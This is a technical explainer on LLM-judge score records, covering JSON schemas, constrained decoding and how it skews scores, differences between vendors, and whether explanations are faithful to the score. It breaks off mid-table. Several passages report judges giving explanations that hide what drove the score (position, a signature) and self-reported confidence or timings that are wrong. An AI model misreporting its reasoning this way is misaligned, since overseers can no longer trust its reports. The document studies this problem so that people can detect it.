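# Structured scores and explanations from language models: how to obtain them and how far to trust them

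## What a score record contains and where each field comes from

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Companies use language models to grade text, such as a chatbot's answers or a customer-support team's replies. They often ask for the grade as a score record, a small block of structured data containing a number, a confidence figure and a few sentences of reasons. Developers store these records, average the scores and set alarms on them, sometimes on the same dashboard as the system's telemetry, which is the routine data (response times, error counts) that running software sends to its operators.

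Some of these numbers come from a clock or a counter, and others are text that the model wrote. The two kinds deserve quite different amounts of trust, even though they look alike on the dashboard.

### How a model writes a number

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The fixed list of tokens it can use is called its vocabulary. To write an answer, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then adds one token to the text, either the most probable one or one picked at random in proportion to the probabilities. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit. By default, any token is available at any step. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a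 curly brace, which a model can produce even where it breaks the format.

A model generates a score the same way it generates other text. When it grades a reply and writes "4", it has put some probability on "4" and some on "3", "5" and everything else, and the software has picked one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade answers from 0 to 100 and gives an example with 60% of the probability on "30" and 40% on "40". The printed score will be 30 or 40, but the average weighted by probability is 30 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 34.

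*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that a protocol that reports only the most probable score discards the shape of the distribution behind it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a reply for which the model puts 95% on "4" gets the same score as one for which it puts 51% on "4" and 49% on "2". A yes-or-no verdict loses just as much information, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes it as a one-bit degradation of the probabilities it came from.

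### Judges, JSON and a short history

A large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or compares pieces of text is called an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. Its judges compared two answers, graded a single answer, or graded with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. For single answers, the prompt asked for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that a program could find the number in the text. Judges usually followed the requested format. In one test of paired comparisons, Claude-v1 broke it in 1.2% of cases under one prompt and 3.8% under another, while GPT-4 never did.

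A program can read a score more reliably from JSON, a text format that writes data as names paired with values inside curly braces. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's developer guide, describes JSON as one of the most widely used formats for exchanging data between applications. A JSON Schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that a JSON record must have. Structured output mode is a setting of the API, the interface through which a developer's software calls the model. The developer supplies a schema, and the service makes the answer fit by blocking tokens that would violate the schema.

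These pieces arrived over about two and a half years. Zheng and colleagues published in June 2023. *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023) reported that OpenAI announced a "JSON mode" on 6 November 2023. The mode was meant to produce valid JSON but did not guarantee which fields it would contain. OpenAI added schema enforcement on 6 August 2024. In its own tests of complex schemas, the new model with enforcement scored 100%, against less than 40% for a GPT-4 version from June 2023. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the launch, recalled that the company's earlier options usually worked but could still return the wrong fields or broken JSON, while open-source tools such as jsonformer had already enforced a schema on models that people ran themselves. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, opened a public beta on 14 November 2025, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*,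 and made the feature generally available in February 2026. Meanwhile, researchers trained or adapted models specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus.

### One record, field by field

Imagine a company that wants to know whether its customer-support replies are true. An LLM judge receives the customer's question, the reply and the relevant page of company policy, and rates the reply's factual accuracy from 1 (badly wrong) to 5 (no errors). A customer has asked about returning opened headphones. The company's software stores this:

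```json
{
  "written_by_judge": {
    "evidence": "You can return opened headphones within 60 days.",
    "score": 5,
    "confidence": 0.95,
    "explanation": "The reply gives the return period stated in the policy."
  },
  "added_by_software": {
    "model_version": "judge-2026-09-01",
    "latency_ms": 1840,
    "output_tokens": 64,
    "stop_reason": "stop"
  }
}
```

The upper half contains self-reported fields, which the model writes about its own judgement, confidence, actions or state. The lower half contains measured fields, which software observes directly.

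| Field | Kind | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| evidence | self-reported | A passage that the judge copied, or claims to have copied, from the reply |
| score | self-reported | A digit that the judge wrote |
| confidence | self-reported | A number that the judge wrote about its own score |
| explanation | self-reported | Sentences that the judge wrote about its own score |
| model_version | measured | A label that the provider's server attaches to the response |
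| latency_ms | measured | A timer in the company's software |
| output_tokens | measured | A counter on the provider's server |
| stop_reason | measured | The server's code for why generation ended |

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026), the client program starts a timer just before it sends the request, then records the elapsed time when the first token arrives and again when the response ends. Token counts are returned with the answer. A sample response in OpenAI's 2024 announcement lists 81 tokens for the prompt, 11 for the completion and 92 in total, along with the model's name and a finish reason. Software should read the finish reason before anything else in the record, because the JSON may be incomplete if the answer reached a length limit. OpenAI's system marks such answers with "length", and Anthropic's uses "max_tokens".

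Measured fields can also be wrong. A latency figure includes network delay and any time spent queued on the server, as well as the model's processing time, and a token count depends on the accuracy of the provider's counter. But these are measurement errors, and an engineer can trace them.

A model's report of how long it took to respond can be far from the time a clock would measure. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks and, straight after each task, asked how many seconds the response had taken. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. In longer jobs with tools, GPT-4o gave "30 seconds" for work that had run for ten minutes. The open model OLMo3-7B's estimate was close, at 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but Garikaparthi attributes the match to coincidence because the model's estimates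 before the tasks had shown no correlation with the real durations (r = −0.06).

This is a short paper by one author, and both OpenAI models are now old, but the reason for the result should still apply to newer models. Elapsed time depends on the hardware, the server load and the network, none of which appear in the text the model continues. Unless software inserts timestamps, the model can't tell how much time has passed. It still produces a plausible number, because that is a likely continuation of the question. If the schema has a field named "seconds_taken", every record will therefore contain a number for it.

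The confidence field in the running example is produced in the same way, and such fields are common. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its current guide for developers, includes an example in which Claude classifies a line of customer feedback, "Great product, but the delivery was slow." The schema has four fields: a category, a list of tags, a sentiment and "confidence: float". It specifies only that the confidence is a float, a number that may have a decimal point. It doesn't specify whether the confidence applies to the category, the sentiment or both, and it would accept 95 as well as 0.95. The values are calibrated if, for example, answers marked 0.95 are right 95 times in 100, and a developer can find that out only by checking many answers.

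Self-reported numbers can still be informative. Garikaparthi also asked for a forecast of the duration before each task, and GPT-5's forecasts correlated with the true durations at r = 0.55, even though the typical forecast was about six times too long. The model seems to have guessed from how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the task with the harder label finished sooner, it correctly picked the slower task only twice. The sample is small, but it suggests that a self-report can track the truth in ordinary cases and go wrong when the surface clue is misleading.

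*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares several judges' ratings of the same solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the scale, while Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10. An 8 from one judge is therefore not equivalent to an 8 from another. The ranking of solutions can be more stable than the scores. Changing the prompt for the GPT-OSS judges shifted the scores, averaged over 64 calls per solution, but hardly changed the ranking, with correlations above 0.9. A score record therefore needs more than the number, and *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends reporting the score range, the rule for extracting the score, and whether the number came from token probabilities or from the printed label.

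The evidence field is self-reported, because the judge writes it, but a program can check that the quoted passage appears in the reply. This check doesn't establish whether the passage influenced the score.

### Well formed, correct, faithful

A tidy record makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether the output is well formed (it fits the schema), whether the score is correct, and whether the explanation is faithful (it correctly identifies what caused the score).

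The headphones record is well formed, so no validator would flag it. Every field is present, the score is a whole number from 1 to 5, the confidence is a number, and generation stopped normally. But suppose the policy page gives customers 30 days to return opened headphones. The reply told the customer 60, so the score of 5 is wrong, and the confidence of 0.95 makes the error worse. Suppose also that the support agent signed the reply "Senior Returns Specialist". When the team deletes only the signature and runs the judge again, the score drops to 2, and the same thing happens on twenty repeats. The signature had raised the score to 5, but the explanation attributes it to a nonexistent match with the policy.

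The three can also fail in other combinations. A judge that misread "30" as "60" on the policy page and scored the reply accordingly would give a wrong score, but its explanation may well be faithful. A judge that ignored the JSON format and answered in a paragraph might still give the correct score.

A record can match its schema and still hold wrong values. OpenAI's guide includes the warning that "Structured Outputs can still contain mistakes." *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from supplied text into JSON. GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its individual values matched the reference answers, and it got the entire record right 46.9% of the time. The scoring is harsh, since "United States" counts as an error where the reference has "American", and the researchers turned off the models'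 step-by-step reasoning where they could. They also work for a vendor whose own model is in the ranking. The useful finding is the gap between 99.3% and 79.8%, but I would not apply the 79.8% to judges, which have no answer in the text to copy.

Enforcing the format may even hide errors, because a program that would stop at a broken record will accept a wrong answer in the right format. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites measurements by Ray (2026) in which hard schema constraints could raise both the share of valid outputs and the share of answers that were valid but wrong. The paper recommends tracking validity and accuracy separately, and also counting the records that fit the schema but are wrong.

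Faithfulness is harder to judge from outside, and early work mostly assumed it. Zheng and colleagues listed explanations among the advantages of LLM judges because they make the output interpretable, but the same paper gives good reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred answer A, which it called more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it preferred answer B and called that one more detailed. Neither explanation mentioned the order, and either would have seemed sensible on its own. This example was chosen to illustrate the problem, but across pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

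## Getting output that always fits the schema

The judge in the headphones example returned every field in the required format. Without a format to follow, the same model might have written "4/5", "Score: four" or a paragraph with no number in it, and a program expecting a digit would have failed. Developers can describe the format in the prompt, check each answer and retry if it's invalid, or have the service block any token that would break the format. Blocking has become the usual choice, but it can change the scores, and it doesn't prevent every invalid record.

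### From asking to enforcing

The weakest method is to describe the format in the prompt without enforcing it. How well this works depends on the model and the schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, an instruction and two examples. Its output fitted 90% of a set of schemas for function calls, but only 13% of a set with 100 to 500 fields each. A score record has only a few fields, so the 90% figure is more relevant.

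A program can also validate each answer and call the model again when the check fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of calls is 1/p. That is nearly eight calls per record at a 13% success rate and 1.08 at 93%. At the higher rate, three attempts in a row fail about 3 times in 10,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a model set to pick the most probable token every time will tend to repeat the same broken answer.

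JSON mode doesn't check the fields against a schema, so `{"rating": "quite good"}` would pass. OpenAI still offers it, but recommends schema enforcement wherever a model supports it. In JSON mode, the prompt must also ask for JSON, or the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows any amount of blank space between its parts, so a filter that checks only for valid JSON won't stop this.

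Strict tool calls also enforce the fields. In a tool call, the model names a function for the developer's software to run and supplies the arguments as JSON. A developer can define a function `record_score` whose arguments are the fields of the score record, then set `strict: true` so the service enforces the schema on them. The setting applies only to the arguments of a call, so a judge could still answer in prose without making one. In OpenAI's 2024 version, the guarantee also did not hold when the model made several calls in parallel.

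Schema-enforced output applies the same control to the answer itself. Anthropic uses one grammar system for both features. OpenAI advises developers to use tool calls to connect a model to functions and data, and schema-enforced output to structure its reply. A judge that only has to return a record therefore needs schema-enforced output.

In OpenAI's 2024 tests, the score rose from under 40% with gpt-4-0613 to 100% with a newer model and constrained decoding, the technique of blocking invalid tokens. The newer model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complex schemas, reached 93% without constrained decoding. These models have long since been replaced, but the results give a rough idea of what the newer model and constrained decoding each added at the time. The model accounted for most of the gain, and constrained decoding removed the remaining failures, which would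 have meant 70 broken records in every thousand.

### How constrained decoding works

The service first converts the JSON Schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe structures nested to any depth. Some other systems use finite-state machines, which are simpler but can't in general track unlimited nesting.

The conversion takes time, so the first request with a new schema is slower. In 2024, OpenAI reported delays of under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and times out if compilation takes longer than 180 seconds.

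After each token, a parser uses the text written so far to determine which tokens can come next. OpenAI's example is a schema with one field, a number called "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but once the model has written `{"val`, a brace is no longer valid and the text has to continue spelling `value`.

The model computes its probabilities as usual, over the whole vocabulary. The software then applies a mask, which sets the probability of every invalid token to zero, and renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Write p(t) for the model's probability for token t given the text so far, V for the set of valid tokens, and q(t) for the constrained probability:

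```
q(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over V)    if t is in V
q(t) = 0                           otherwise
```

The constrained distribution q gives each valid token a probability proportional to its original probability, and gives invalid tokens a probability of zero. The software picks a token from q, adds it to the text, updates the parser and repeats.

This extra work doesn't have to slow the model down. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field's name, software can insert the text without running the model. Geng and colleagues found that Guidance, an open-source engine that does this, took about 6 milliseconds per token on function-call schemas, compared with 15 for the same model without constraints. Outlines, another open-source engine, took about 30, plus three and a half seconds to compile each schema.

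### When the mask removes the judge's doubt

Suppose the headphones judge never received the policy page. When it generates the score, the schema allows only the values 1 to 5, but the model's most probable continuation is a refusal to guess. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| begins "cannot judge" | 0.60 | 0 |
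| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The probabilities of the valid tokens add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. The company stores a 4, a 3 or a 5, with an average of 3.9 over many runs. The records don't show that 60% of the probability was on invalid tokens, so a judge that had read the policy and split its probability 50/30/20 between the same scores would produce identical records.

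OpenAI warns developers about this kind of failure: the model always tries to follow the schema, so an input that has nothing to do with the schema can lead to invented values. The company suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. But the instruction can only work if the schema has a value for the model to use:

```json
"score": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["1", "2", "3", "4", "5", "cannot_judge"]
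}
```

An enum is a list of permitted values. The values here are all strings, so the model chooses between the digits and "cannot" at the same position, just after the opening quotation mark, and the mask leaves the 0.60 probability in place. The prompt should still explain when to use the "cannot" option, since the model may otherwise give it little probability.

A team can test for hidden uncertainty by sending the judge a few dozen replies with the policy page removed. If every reply still gets a score, the prompt or the schema needs work. With an open model, the team can also log the total probability of the valid tokens before renormalising, which is 0.40 here. A low total means the model put most of its probability on tokens the mask removed.

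### When a valid beginning has an unlikely ending

The mask checks only whether a token could still lead to a valid record, not how likely the model is to complete one. For example, a model might start a record with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without the mask, only 10% of its continuations from A would end in a valid record, while all of its continuations from B would. Both beginnings are legal, so with step-by-step masking the model still starts with A 90% of the time and is then forced into a valid ending.

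Now let the model write 1,000 records without constraints and throw away the invalid ones. Of the 900 that begin with A, 90 survive. All 100 that begin with B survive. A therefore accounts for 90 of the 190 valid records:

```
0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47%
```

Validating each output and retrying independently until one passes also gives 47%. This method, called rejection sampling, exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. In this example, it takes more than five attempts per usable record.

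Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* how far masking can drift from those preferences. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs were correct. They then imposed a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only one starting with 0, which is 00000. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model began with 0 about half the time and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

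The aim of grammar-aligned decoding is to produce only valid outputs while keeping the model's relative preferences among them. This requires a different rule for each token:

```
Q(t) is proportional to p(t) × c(t)
```

Here c(t) is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it wrote without constraints after t. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality. In the example above, c is 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B. Ordinary masking in effect sets every c above zero to 1.

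Computing c exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real model. Park and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp. The first output comes from plain masking. ASAp then uses the probability that the mask removed along the way to lower its estimate of c for the beginnings it has tried. In the binary example, one sample of 00000 cuts the estimated valid probability of strings starting with 0 from 0.45 to less than one in a billion, so later samples nearly always start with 1.

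ASAp was slow on real tasks, and its benefits were uneven. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 programming and parsing problems. On one problem, ASAp returned 1,588 correct programs and masking returned 12, but on another, ASAp returned 69 and masking 363. Following the model's own probabilities more closely helps only when those probabilities favor the right answer. Overall, they found no strong effect on how many problems the model could solve.

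Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the correction needs. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) let ASAp draw only 100 samples per grammar, and on 11 of 14 grammars its distribution was further from the target than plain masking's. On one database-query grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes. Their alternative, SHIM, collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar, labels each as valid or invalid, and trains a small statistical model to predict c from the parser's current state and the candidate token. SHIM's distribution was four to five times closer to the target than masking's, with almost no loss of speed. The tests used one 7-billion-parameter model on short logical formulas and four database queries, so the result may not apply to JSON records.

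*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which reach a target distribution through repeated random revisions. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model in advance to suit the grammar, and reports an average gain of 9.8 points over constrained decoding that always takes the most probable valid token. Ordinary services don't appear to include such corrections. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), the kind of pipeline that serves JSON to applications samples from the step-by-step distribution, which corresponds to the 90% in the example above.

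For a score record, the size of the problem depends on how often the model would produce a valid record without enforcement. Neither masking nor conditioning on validity ever makes a complete valid record less probable. With masking, this is because each step divides by a total of at most 1. If the model fits the schema 99% of the time without enforcement, the two methods can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 1%, so the frequency of any score can differ by at most one percentage point. In the A and B example, only 19% of free outputs are valid, so a gap as large as the 43 points there is possible. A team can estimate how often its own model produces valid records by running a few hundred items with the same instructions and enforcement switched off.

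The conditioned distribution isn't always better for grading. Suppose A stands for `"error_found": true`, and the next field must name the error from a short list. In nine cases out of ten, the error the model would have named isn't on the list. Conditioning on valid records cuts the share of reported errors from 90% to 47%, only because the list is too short. Masking keeps the share at 90% but puts the wrong kind of error in the next field. Adding "other" to the list solves both problems and takes much less work than a new decoding algorithm.

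### How much of JSON Schema the engines enforce

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and an engine enforces only those its developers have implemented. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on almost 10,000 schemas, most of them from public software projects. A schema counted towards an engine's declared coverage if the engine accepted it, and towards its empirical coverage if the output then passed a validator. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it measures how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

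OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields, but every output complied. Guidance accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41% of all the schemas, or 69% of those it accepted. The function-call schemas were much easier. OpenAI accepted 89% and complied on all of those, while four open-source engines produced valid output for 93% to 96% of the schemas. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the commercial services ran their own models and the open engines ran Llama-3.2-1B. Timeouts also counted as failures.

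An engine can be too strict and block some valid answers, or too loose and let invalid ones through. Geng and colleagues checked for both problems with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid output through in 38, while Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and let invalid output through in 1. For a score record, a compile error is the safer failure because the developer sees it on the first day. If the engine silently ignores a constraint, the developer may not notice until the model breaks it.

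These measurements date from early 2025, and vendors have added features since. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced support for numeric limits and recursive schemas that November, and Anthropic opened its beta the same month. The coverage percentages are therefore a poor guide to what these services accept today, so developers should check each constraint in the vendor's documentation.

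### Differences between vendors

The score in the running example must be between 1 and 5. OpenAI supports `minimum` and `maximum` for numbers, except on fine-tuned models (those a customer has trained further). Google's *Structured outputs*, the current guide for its Gemini models, also lists both keywords as supported. Anthropic doesn't support them, and a raw request that includes either one returns an error.

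Most helpers in Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries it supplies for calling the API, work around this. Before sending the schema, they move the limit into the field's description. Helpers that validate responses then check the answer against the original schema, so if the model still writes a 7, the developer's software rejects it.

When a score's range isn't enforced, masking can produce a number outside it. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that would write "89,000" in a field where commas are invalid. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then write "890000". In the same way, a judge that would have written 4.5 in a whole-number field could end up with 45. Listing the permitted scores as an enum avoids the problem, and all three vendors support enums.

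| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest number | Enforced, except on fine-tuned models | Not enforced by the service; some SDK helpers check afterwards | Listed as supported |
| List of permitted values | Supported | Supported, but capitalisation may change | Supported |
| Number of items in a list | Minimum and maximum, except on fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Minimum and maximum |
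| Optional fields | Not allowed; the field can hold null instead | Up to 24 per request | Allowed |

Anthropic's service doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of text values in enums, so a schema that permits "Partly correct" may yield "Partly Correct". The response still finishes normally and carries no warning. A dashboard that counts exact matches will miss those records or show them as a separate category. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values and avoiding enum values that differ only in capitalisation.

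A schema can also force an empty answer. A developer may want scores for several criteria in a map, with each criterion's name as the key and its score as the value. Anthropic requires the schema to list every key in advance. If the keys aren't listed, its Python and TypeScript SDKs send the map as an object with no fields, so the only valid output is `{}`, which contains no scores. Naming each criterion in the schema fixes this, as does using a list of pairs, each with a name and a score.

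### Why a record can still be missing or broken

Safety refusals take priority over the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic sets the stop reason to "refusal" but still returns status code 200 and bills for the tokens, so software that checks only the status code will try to parse the refusal as JSON. A model is likely to refuse more often when grading abusive messages than when grading delivery complaints, so the missing records won't be a random sample.

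Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning might trigger a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction", and advises asking for a short explanation instead. OpenAI's 2024 announcement had recommended a separate field for reasoning steps, so a team that moves an old schema unchanged from OpenAI to Anthropic could lose records to refusals.

When an answer is cut off at its token limit, Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher limit. OpenAI's content filter can also stop the output partway through, and the finish reason is then "content_filter". In either case, the fragment may contain a complete score field. Teams that keep such scores should mark them, because scores from truncated records may come disproportionately from long explanations.

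Google tells developers to validate values in their own application even when the JSON is syntactically correct, which is sensible with any vendor. The software should first check the stop reason and rule out a refusal, then validate the record against the full original schema, including any limits the service ignored. If it also stores the cause of each failure, an engineer can tell whether the token limit is too low or the judge model is refusing to grade certain messages.

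## Placing the reasoning, the score and the explanation

A model writes a record from top to bottom, and every token depends on the text before it. An explanation can therefore change the score only if the model writes the explanation first.

The headphones judge could use either of these schemas, which differ only in the order of the fields. In this one, the score comes first:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
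  "properties": {
    "score": { "type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] },
    "explanation": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["score", "explanation"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Here the explanation comes first:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": { "type": "string" },
    "score": { "type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] }
  },
  "required": ["explanation", "score"],
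  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

JSON attaches no meaning to field order, so a validator accepts the same records under both schemas. But the score comes from different probabilities. Write x for the prompt, e for an explanation and s for a score:

```
score first:         P(s | x)
explanation first:   sum over all e of  P(e | x) × P(s | x, e)
```

If the score comes first, the judge bases it on the prompt alone, whereas if the explanation comes first, the score depends on both the prompt and the explanation. Suppose 70% of the explanations mention that the reply says 60 days and the policy says 30, and the judge always gives a 2 after them. The other 30% miss the difference, and the judge always gives a 5 after those. The company will store 2s and 5s in those proportions, each with an explanation that agrees with it.

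When the score comes first, the explanation will usually agree with it too, but for a different reason. Once the judge has written a 5, the most likely continuation is a reason for that score, even if the judge would have flagged the wrong return period had it written the explanation first.

Putting the explanation before the score doesn't guarantee a better score, because a mistake in the explanation carries over into the score. This order also doesn't prove that the explanation determined the score.

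### The order a service actually uses

OpenAI's service writes the fields in the order the schema lists them. The maths example in OpenAI's guide puts a list of solution steps before `final_answer`, so a developer who copies the pattern gets the reasoning first. Google announced in November 2025 that Gemini 2.5 and later models also follow the schema's order.

Anthropic keeps the schema's order with one exception: Claude writes all the required fields first, then the optional ones. This can undo a careful design. Imagine a team that lists the explanation first but makes it optional, because it doesn't need one for every reply:

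```json
"properties": {
  "explanation": { "type": "string" },
  "score": { "type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] }
},
"required": ["score"]
```

If the explanation field is optional and the score is required, Claude will write the score first and may leave out the explanation. The record is still valid, and the team gets no warning. Anthropic recommends marking every field as required. If some records have no explanation, the field can stay required but allow null, so that it keeps its place in the order.

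The stored record may not show the problem either, because some logging tools sort fields alphabetically, which puts "explanation" before "score" regardless of which the model wrote first. The raw text of the response, before any software has parsed it, shows the original order.

### What a judge gains by explaining first

Feng, Wang and colleagues found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) that most judges become less consistent when they can't give an explanation before the verdict. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and asked judges to compare every pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. A consistent judge prefers the same answer both times. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences between them were small.

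In the main experiment, the judges had to give a detailed explanation and then a verdict. In a follow-up, they had to give only the verdict, and consistency fell for most judges on both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse without the explanation, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to capability, with weaker models needing the explanation and top models managing without it. Their main results make me doubt that. With explanations, Qwen3-30B contradicted itself on 41% of the hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47%, so the supposedly stronger judge was less consistent. Some judges may also write a rather different explanation each time, adding as much noise as the explanation removes. A team can't tell from a model's general reputation whether its judge needs the explanation.

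The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer would score perfectly. Across the 13 models, however, inconsistency had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the error rate on a benchmark with known correct preferences. The follow-up removed the explanation, whereas a developer would more likely move it below the score. The two changes should have nearly the same effect on the verdict, because in both cases the model picks it before writing any explanation. The only difference is whether the prompt mentions an explanation to come.

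Another of their experiments suggests that some of the text before the score belongs in the prompt. A judge wrote grading criteria once for each question and used them for every pair of answers. Contradictions between the two answer orders fell by 16%. Without fixed criteria, a judge can pick new ones in each explanation, and two replies with the same fault may get different scores because the judge mentioned it in only one explanation.

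The effect is much larger on maths problems, which have known answers. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition set. The model solved 56% when it could reason freely, 59% with a small JSON format that had a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and 17% when the prompt asked for JSON with only the answer.

The other three models in this test lost little or no accuracy with answer-only JSON. Fan described the format in the prompt without enforcing it, so these models may have worked through the problem outside the JSON before answering. A stricter setup supports this explanation. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its solution through a tool call, the model wrote only the call's arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. With answer-only JSON in the prompt, its accuracy had fallen only to 54%.

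The result matters for the `record_score` function described earlier, since forcing the call is an obvious way to make sure a record arrives. If the call is optional, the model may skip it. GPT-4o wrote text as well as a call in 70 of 100 responses and kept its accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini used the tool in only 8. Schema-enforced output with the explanation first avoids both problems. A judge checking a return period against a policy page also has less to lose from a forced call, because the task is far easier than competition maths.

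### Does asking for JSON make the reasoning worse?

Even when the reasoning comes first, it is still written inside a JSON string, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether that makes the reasoning worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that requiring JSON, XML or YAML lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter requirements lowered it more. Part of the problem on one task was that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode wrote the answer before the reason. The developers of Outlines replied that the structured tests had used worse prompts than the free-text tests, and found that structured output did at least as well with better prompts.

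The models in that dispute are long out of date, but the objection about prompts was sound. A format requirement changes both the instructions and the choice of tokens, so a fair test has to separate the two effects.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this by running the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and some of the models on writing tasks too. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For maths, the structure had only a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

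Six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Testing them on the three reasoning tasks, with the four formats and the two decoding settings, gave 144 comparisons with free-form answers. Accuracy was significantly worse in 72, significantly better in 4, and not clearly different in 68.

Most of the accuracy loss came from the format instructions. Lee and colleagues found a significant loss in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it, and in the other 3 it appeared only under constrained decoding. Free-form answers were right 61.5% of the time. Across all formats, accuracy was 57.3% with instructions alone and 55.7% with constrained decoding, which raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%.

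A developer who switches off enforcement to protect the judge's reasoning will therefore usually gain little and get more broken records. Better decoding algorithms, such as the corrections to masking described earlier, can likewise recover only a small part of the loss. But some losses from enforcement are larger than average. On maths problems with JSON output, three of the six open models lost 6 to 11 points from enforcement, on top of what they had lost from the prompt. Anyone running a small open model as a judge should measure its performance with and without enforcement.

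Part of the explanation seems to be that models reason more briefly when they have to fill in a format. In 71% of roughly 110,000 pairs of answers, the structured version was shorter, and the median reduction over all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the two versions were about the same length, and more than 40% of the time when the lengths differed most. This is a correlation, and harder questions may well cause both the difference in length and the errors.

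Newer closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and sometimes improved, while the older GPT-5 nano lost about 5 points on average. In one case, though, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59 points. The service was enforcing an XML grammar, and the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. It had no such trouble with enforced JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its structured output mainly on JSON. The failed answers were less than half as long as usual, so a sudden drop in output tokens is an easy warning sign to monitor.

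### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Fan's results for Haiku 4.5 look like a contradiction. On hard maths problems, it scored 80.7% with a detailed prompt for a prose answer and 52.5% with a JSON prompt that asked for the same content. Both studies name the same model, but almost everything else differs:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
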